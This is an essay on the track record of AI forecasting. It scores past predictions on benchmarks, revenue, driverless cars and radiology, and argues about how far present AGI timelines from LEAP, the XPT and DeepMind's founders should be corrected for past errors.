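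The SWE-bench forecast of 88% was only seven points too high, but the score rose by little more than half as much as expected. Many respondents reasonably argued that scores usually climb quickly once they start rising, and that companies were training their models specifically for this test. But 88% was a very high forecast, since only 87% of the problems had been solved by any of the models Epoch AI had tested.

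The respondents made the opposite mistake on Cybench and forecast scores that were too low. Some ignored the trend because the problems looked hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract attention from regulators, but Anthropic published a high score.

The largest error was in forecasting revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would grow to two to three times its starting level, which would have given at most $19 billion from the correct figure, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated how fast its revenue would grow.

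Forecasters also overestimated how much the public would care. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Four more questions were about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category during the year, so nobody could score that forecast. For the other three, respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three rose, and the last was the most surprising, at 1.7 bits. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but the level could also rise if a model gave substantial help to people with only basic training.

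### Forecasts for 2026

Several forecasts for 2026 can already be checked. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published her forecasts for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence after reviewing her earlier results. For 2025, she had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath but underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion.

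| Question | Cotra's forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | median 169 | 174 |
| yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | median $110 billion | about $118 billion without xAI |
| AI can solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | about 80% | yes, in July |
| AI can write a paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal from scratch | about 20% | yes, if the Navier–Stokes proof counts |

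The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. When Cotra made her forecast, the best score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She roughly continued that trend and forecast 169, the exact score OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later reached. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 then reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. With seven weeks of the year remaining, the best score had risen by 20 points, a third more than she had forecast.

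The revenue figure in the table is four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, plus the $50 billion a year that The Wall Street Journal reported for OpenAI at the end of November. This is a rough estimate, because the two companies count sales through partners differently and Cotra's question is about December. But the total is close to her median, which suggests that she learned from her miss the year before.

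In mathematics, she expected AI to solve olympiad problems but probably not to write publishable research. Whether the agents' proof was "from scratch", as her wording requires, is debatable because they built on a strategy that two mathematicians had developed. If the proof counts, the surprisal is 2.3 bits.

### Miles Brundage's yearly forecasts

Miles Brundage, who had analysed AlphaGo's progress, also scored his own predictions. His record is a useful contrast because he was optimistic about AI and erred by expecting progress too soon.

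Brundage began with Atari games. Researchers score a program on each of several dozen games, with a professional tester's score set at 100%, and take the median. In spring 2016 Brundage fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the published medians, and predicted that the best program's median would be about 190–250% by the end of the year. He later judged this roughly right. For the end of 2017, he was 80% confident that the best median would be between 300% and 500%.

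In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), Brundage counted that forecast as correct because a DeepMind system, Ape-X, had reached 434%. But Ape-X used much more computing power than earlier systems. The best result with resources similar to those of 2016 was 223%. The researcher Marc Bellemare, who helped Brundage check the results, thought such scores partly measured how much hardware researchers had.

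Seven of Brundage's eleven scorable forecasts for 2017 came true. All four misses overestimated progress:

- At 70%, he expected a program to do much better than humans at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which players must explore for a long time before they score.
- At 70%, he expected an impressive result in transfer learning, which means using skills from one task in another.
- At 60%, he expected programs to match people on most tests of speech recognition.
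- At 60%, he expected one of the top three programs in a StarCraft tournament to use deep learning. The program in fourth place did.

He calculated his Brier score as 0.22, but that accidentally includes a twelfth forecast he had said he would exclude. Without it, the score is 0.21. His probabilities implied that about 7.8 of the eleven forecasts would come true, so he was only slightly overconfident.

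Brundage concluded that he had missed on speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge because he relied on a few optimistic experts. On transfer learning, he had assumed that a popular research area would soon produce results, but researchers are also drawn to problems because they are hard. His extrapolations of numerical trends did better than his other forecasts. He also pointed out that some of his questions had no upper limit, so the results could show that he was too optimistic but not that he was too pessimistic.

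One forecast was still unresolved when he wrote the review. He had given a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. AlphaStar did so that December, but DeepMind did not announce it until January 2019.

### Driverless cars and radiologists

People promised the best-known late milestones too early, as Simon and Newell did with their ten-year forecast for chess. Car and technology companies gave unusually clear deadlines.

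| Date | Promise | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| August 2016 | Ford: cars without steering wheels or pedals for ride-hailing services | 2021 | Argo AI, the company developing Ford's system, shut down in 2022 |
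| October 2016 | Elon Musk of Tesla: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | end of 2017 | Tesla missed the deadline |
| April 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

By 2026, driverless taxis were an ordinary service in some places. In February, Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas. Brin's forecast was about three years too early, and Musk's for 2020 was wrong by much more. But the taxis ran only in selected areas and were far from being able to drive anywhere.

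AI researchers were more cautious than the companies. In the 2016 survey, they expected AI to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and by 2023 the expected date had moved later.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the other famous forecast at a conference in Toronto in November 2016. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though it might take ten.

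Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In May 2025, The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been talking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is his later account, but his original words were also about doing better than radiologists, not replacing them. Some programs match specialists at finding particular diseases in particular kinds of scan. His advice to stop training radiologists was still wrong, because it assumed that a program that reads images well can do the rest of the job.

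Both cases also show that a system can perform well without being ready for use. A car that handles 95% of junctions safely is useless, though the same success rate on a benchmark would look excellent. Hospitals and transport authorities also need time to test a system and decide who is responsible when it fails. To try to avoid this problem, the surveys of researchers were about what was feasible, whereas the companies had promised a product.

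AI skeptics cite these cases for much the same reason that enthusiasts cite AlphaGo. The cases prove that some milestones came late but can't show how often that happens.

### Whether the errors follow a pattern

Some of the errors depended on who made the forecast. Companies with a product to sell were far too optimistic about self-driving cars, and Brundage thought he had listened too much to optimists. But general optimism about AI predicted accuracy poorly. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. Cotra came third despite overestimating scores on most benchmarks.

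Forecasts one year ahead were mostly much closer than those for 2050. The long-range errors may be less one-sided than they look, because in 2026 a forecast of 2050 can be shown to be too late but not too early, whereas a forecast of 2019 can be shown to be either. The forecasts for the Putnam and the unsolved mathematics problems were wrong, but we don't yet know how many of the other long-range forecasts will prove too early.

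Whether a milestone came early or late was most clearly related to the type of task. Among the 2016 forecasts that Levermore could check, the milestones that came early mostly involved language and code, while the late ones involved games and a robot. The largest errors were in mathematics and came from both the 2016 and 2023 surveys. The late arrival of driverless cars and the slow progress on adversarial images in Steinhardt's contest also fit this pattern.

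One plausible explanation is that language models could learn from a huge amount of existing text, code and proofs, and that computers can automatically check many answers in mathematics and programming. There was no comparable amount of data for folding clothes. Mistakes also matter less in mathematics, because failed attempts at a proof can be discarded.

The pattern has exceptions. Poker was not late, and on a generous reading neither were Atari games, while progress in 2025 on SWE-bench, which is entirely about code, was slower than forecast. The pattern would also have been hard to use for forecasting in 2016. Reinforcement learning had just mastered Go and language models could barely write a coherent paragraph, so researchers had good reason to expect AI to master games first.

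## Whether today's forecasts should be discounted

Many of today's disputed AI forecasts are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly AI that can do almost all the mental work people do. The predicted dates range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some people would move them earlier because AI has so often beaten expectations, while others would move them later because AI researchers have a history of promising too much. Still others think only certain kinds of forecast need correcting.

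### The argument for earlier dates

The argument for moving the dates earlier has two premises:

1. Forecasters have usually expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.
2. Today's forecasters are making the same mistake.
3. Therefore AGI will probably arrive earlier than they expect.

The best recent evidence for the first premise is Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. So did Todd, even though critics had accused him in 2025 of believing company hype. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. He estimates that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months.

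The second year of Jacob Steinhardt's contest is weaker evidence than Grey and Segerie suggest when they write that forecasters "again underestimated progress". Only Hypermind's contestants clearly did so, and only on MMLU.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a more recent mistake by LEAP's experts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, one reader pointed out that earlier models had been tested on a set of only 15 problems. Out of 15, a score of 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two.

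The best reply to this argument is that forecasters learn from their surprises. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If the panel has already adjusted for past surprises, moving its dates earlier because of them would count them twice.

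The panel may still not have raised its forecasts enough. In the spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model could handle software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. The earlier forecast was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, the research group METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Four surprises with one cause

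The XPT's results seem to prove that forecasters were badly biased. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the probabilities that participants had given to what happened on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and at the olympiad. If the four results were independent, the probability of all of them would be:

domain experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0020, or 1 in 500

superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031, or 1 in 32,000

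These figures are misleading even if we accept independence. Multiplying several probabilities usually gives a small number, just as any particular sequence of ten coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024. A fairer test is how often well-calibrated forecasters would get a product this low. With four independent results, they would do as badly as the experts about 7% of the time and as badly as the superforecasters about 0.3% of the time.

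But the four results were not independent. Better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks, and language models then won gold at the olympiad. A forecaster who did not expect language models to improve this much was likely to be wrong about all four.

XPT participants also seem to have underestimated growth in spending on AI training, which is one cause of AI progress. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected this spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and experts, not all of whom specialised in AI, expected 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch AI's estimate was 34% to 91%. At 11% a year, spending would grow 1.7-fold in five years, while at Epoch AI's rates it would grow between 4-fold and 26-fold. This one error could have lowered a participant's forecasts for every AI question.

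We can estimate how much the shared cause matters by making some assumptions. Suppose the experts gave a 15% chance to a surge in language models, and the superforecasters gave it 5%. Suppose also that a surge would give an 80% chance of the MATH result, 80% for MMLU, 90% for QuALITY and 40% for the olympiad gold. The probability of a surge followed by all four results is then:

domain experts: 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.035, or 1 in 29

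superforecasters: 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.012, or 1 in 87

The chance of getting all four results without a surge is too small to matter. Whether or not these assumptions hold, it can't be higher than the chance of the least likely result alone.

| Assumption | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| four independent results | 1 in 500 (9.0 bits) | 1 in 32,000 (15.0 bits) |
| one shared cause, as above | 1 in 29 (4.9 bits) | 1 in 87 (6.4 bits) |
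| results as closely linked as possible | 1 in 12 (3.5 bits) | 1 in 43 (5.4 bits) |

The four results therefore tell us only a little more than the olympiad result does by itself.

### Correcting a 20% forecast

Suppose that experts now give a 20% chance to some advance in AI, and we want to correct it using the XPT results. Three assumptions are needed:

- Before seeing the results, we think there is a 50% chance that experts give the right odds for fast progress in AI, a 25% chance that the true odds are twice as high, and a 25% chance that they are half as high.
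- The results had a shared cause, with the probabilities used above.
- Any bias in the old forecasts also affects the new one.

A 20% forecast means odds of 1:4. Doubling the odds gives 2:4, or 33%, and halving them gives 1:8, or 11%. Likewise, the experts' 15% chance of a surge becomes 26% or 8%. Because the surge happened, we multiply each starting weight by the chance of a surge in that row, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%.

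| True odds | Starting weight | Chance of a surge | New weight | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twice the experts' odds | 25% | 26% | 41% | 33% |
| the same | 50% | 15% | 47% | 20% |
| half the experts' odds | 25% | 8% | 13% | 11% |

Averaging the last column by the new weights gives:

0.41 × 33% + 0.47 × 20% + 0.13 × 11% ≈ 24%

The 20% forecast should therefore rise to about 24%, based on the experts' figures and a shared cause. Treating the four results as independent would have raised it to 30%. With a shared cause, the superforecasters' figures give 25%, even though their 1 in 32,000 looks much worse than the experts' 1 in 500.

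The corrected forecast depends heavily on how large a bias we consider possible. If the true odds could be four times the forecast odds or a quarter of them, a 20% forecast becomes 36%, although the starting weights alone would raise it to 24%. The third assumption matters too. If there is only an even chance that a bias about test scores carries over to the new question, a 20% forecast rises to about 22%.

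### The argument for later dates

People who distrust short timelines usually reason as follows:

1. AI researchers have been predicting human-level AI within a few decades since the 1950s, and they have been wrong.
2. Today's short timelines rest on the same kind of judgement.
3. Therefore AGI will probably arrive later than these forecasts suggest.

The usual source for the first premise is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), which covers 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Of the 62 that it attributes to experts, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern.

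They also explained why experts might be bad at predicting AGI. People develop good judgement when they make similar decisions repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, but forecasters of AGI usually get no such feedback.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like other people's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that they had taken a spreadsheet column to show whether an expert had made each prediction, when it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

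When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from people working specifically on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The data were very sparse, but they suggest that a discount for optimism should depend on who made the forecast.

The 15 failed predictions also can't show that forecasters as a whole were too optimistic. AGI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction that had failed by then was too early, and a prediction of 2100 could not have failed yet.

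Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources for many predictions. He concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers have exaggerated some of it. In 1970, for example, Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Still, some early forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994.

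After about 1973, researchers became more careful. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Muehlhauser examined an edited version of the collection of forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala used. It contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. It is a poor sample, because 46 of its 65 individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser therefore advised against drawing strong conclusions from its patterns.

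A 1972 survey that he describes is better evidence of early optimism. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later. Linear interpolation between the 20-year and 50-year marks puts the median at about 2013, so the typical respondent was at least 13 years too early. But a large minority expected it after 2022, so the optimism was not universal.

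Even if we accept the whole record of failed predictions, it doesn't support the argument's conclusion. Armstrong and Sotala recommended "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" of any AGI forecast, which makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. For example, they took the age of the Riemann hypothesis as a hint that it was probably not about to be solved, but warned that such breakthroughs are very hard to predict. The hypothesis was proved 14 years later.

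There is better evidence for discounting the most aggressive recent forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the group's April 2025 scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027, and estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. The average across individual predictions was 75%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later put the pace at 70–90%.

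The events the scenario set for the end of 2027 were 32 months away when it appeared. At 65% of the scenario's pace, they would take 32 / 0.65 ≈ 49 months and happen in mid-2029. At 70–90%, they would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. The AI Futures Project thinks slower growth in computing power and staff will delay them further, to about mid-2030 on its earlier estimate. The measured error therefore justifies delaying this scenario by a few months to a few years, but not decades.

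### The argument for adjusting only some forecasts

Both arguments treat AI forecasts as if they all had the same fault. The third argument denies this:

1. The size and direction of past errors depended on who made the forecast, how they made it, and how far ahead it looked.
2. A correction is justified only for forecasts like those that produced the error.
3. Therefore we should correct some kinds of forecast and leave others alone.

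The XPT supports the first premise. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than domain experts did, though the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both groups were too optimistic about another technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Their median forecasts for its 2024 price were $4.50 a kilogram (superforecasters) and $3.50 (experts), but the actual price was $7.50.

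The forecasting method mattered more than the type of forecaster. Individual XPT participants beat neither trend extrapolation nor an algorithm that assumed nothing would change. Both algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Group medians were more accurate than individuals, with weak evidence that they beat the no-change algorithm but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

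Other work also favours simple models over unaided judgement. Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* reports this conclusion from a follow-up study of five well-known cases, which also found that experts were generally overconfident. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* suggests that extrapolation can work because long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable. Extrapolation is less useful when there is almost no trend to extend, as with the MATH benchmark in 2021.

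Accuracy also depended on what was being forecast. Respondents to the 2025 survey in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* forecast benchmark scores much more accurately than revenue. Ajeya Cotra had been too optimistic about benchmarks and too pessimistic about revenue, which she called "the reverse of the conventional wisdom" in Planned Obsolescence.

A sceptic can reply that there are too few independent results to support a separate correction for each kind of forecast. If you divide a short record by forecaster, method, horizon and subject, you will find patterns that are due to chance. After the XPT, for example, it seemed sensible to move superforecasters' dates earlier by more than experts'. But in LEAP's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.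 Applying the old correction would have widened that gap, which would have been a mistake unless the superforecasters were still too slow.

The third argument is still the strongest, as long as the corrections are small and based on measured errors. Its practical lesson for most readers is to prefer the median forecast of a large group to a single expert's forecast, and to compare that median with the trend if there is one.

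### From test scores to general AI

All the measured errors come from questions that had answers within a few years, and most of the AI questions were about tests. The XPT's organisers compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risk of global catastrophes by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. We therefore can't yet use short-run accuracy to decide whether to believe the optimists or the pessimists about the long run. More XPT questions will resolve in 2030.

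Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, whose machine learning problems are self-contained and give quick feedback. A real research project may involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A model could therefore score very well on RE-Bench without being able to automate AI research.

Evidence on how much AI speeds up actual work is mixed. The AI Futures Project cites a controlled trial by METR in which open-source developers took longer when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. Anthropic's technical staff later estimated, from their own impressions, that AI roughly doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project expects a much smaller gain for research as a whole because experiments also need computing power.

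People can therefore agree about benchmarks and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, with the researcher Ege Erdil. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how closely test scores track progress towards general AI, so new benchmark records will not settle it.

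Economic effects don't always lag behind test scores. AI companies' revenue, for example, grew faster in 2025 than even enthusiasts had forecast. But revenue shows what customers will pay for AI, not whether it can do whole jobs or make the economy grow faster. A correction based on benchmarks should therefore be smaller when we apply it to forecasts of AGI, and for some economic forecasts it may even be in the wrong direction.

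### Forecasts now on record

The largest recent set of AGI forecasts comes from LEAP's spring 2026 survey, which the institute published in June. To meet the survey's demanding standard, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Respondents forecast whether and when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

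The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The headline date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 25%), about a 40% chance by 2050, and a 50% chance only by around 2057. These figures are approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't exactly give the median of the products.

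The experts' 20% for 2039 matches the forecast in the worked example, so the correction raises it to about 24%. Their probability rises by nearly two percentage points a year in this period, so a four-point increase moves the date about two years earlier. If the bias has only an even chance of carrying over from benchmarks to AGI, the shift is about one year.

Readers should also check what a panel's percentages refer to. In 2025 LEAP asked its panelists what share of the panel would later say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. It later corrected this in *Introducing LEAP*, after critics pointed out that someone who is 51% sure that a third of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure of it.

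In the XPT in 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The same correction raises these only to about 1.4% and 12%. But we have learned far more about AI from four years of progress than from the correction, so replacing these forecasts makes more sense than adjusting them.

They will still be useful for comparing the two groups. If Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030, the experts will outscore the superforecasters by log₂(9) ≈ 3.2 bits. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will outscore the experts by only about 0.1 bits.

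DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg expect AGI much sooner. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis expected AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years. On 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (Digg, November 2026).

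Todd found that company leaders' six-month promises took up to three times as long. Applying the same factor to Hassabis's forecast would give a date between 2028 and 2035. Legg's deadline was 13 months away, and tripling that would move it to early 2030. Applying a finding about six-month promises to these longer forecasts is speculative, and Legg already allowed a 35% chance of missing the deadline. Company leaders' accuracy also varies by subject. Hassabis was roughly right about when AI would solve a Millennium problem, while Sergey Brin and Elon Musk were too early about driverless cars.

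These corrections can't close the gap between the forecasts of DeepMind's founders and those of LEAP's experts. Moving the experts' median two years earlier still leaves it in the 2050s, and tripling the wait Hassabis predicted gives 2035 at the latest. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. A system could have human-level cognition in Hassabis's sense and still fail LEAP's test because it costs too much, does badly in a few occupations, or hasn't yet convinced most of the panel.
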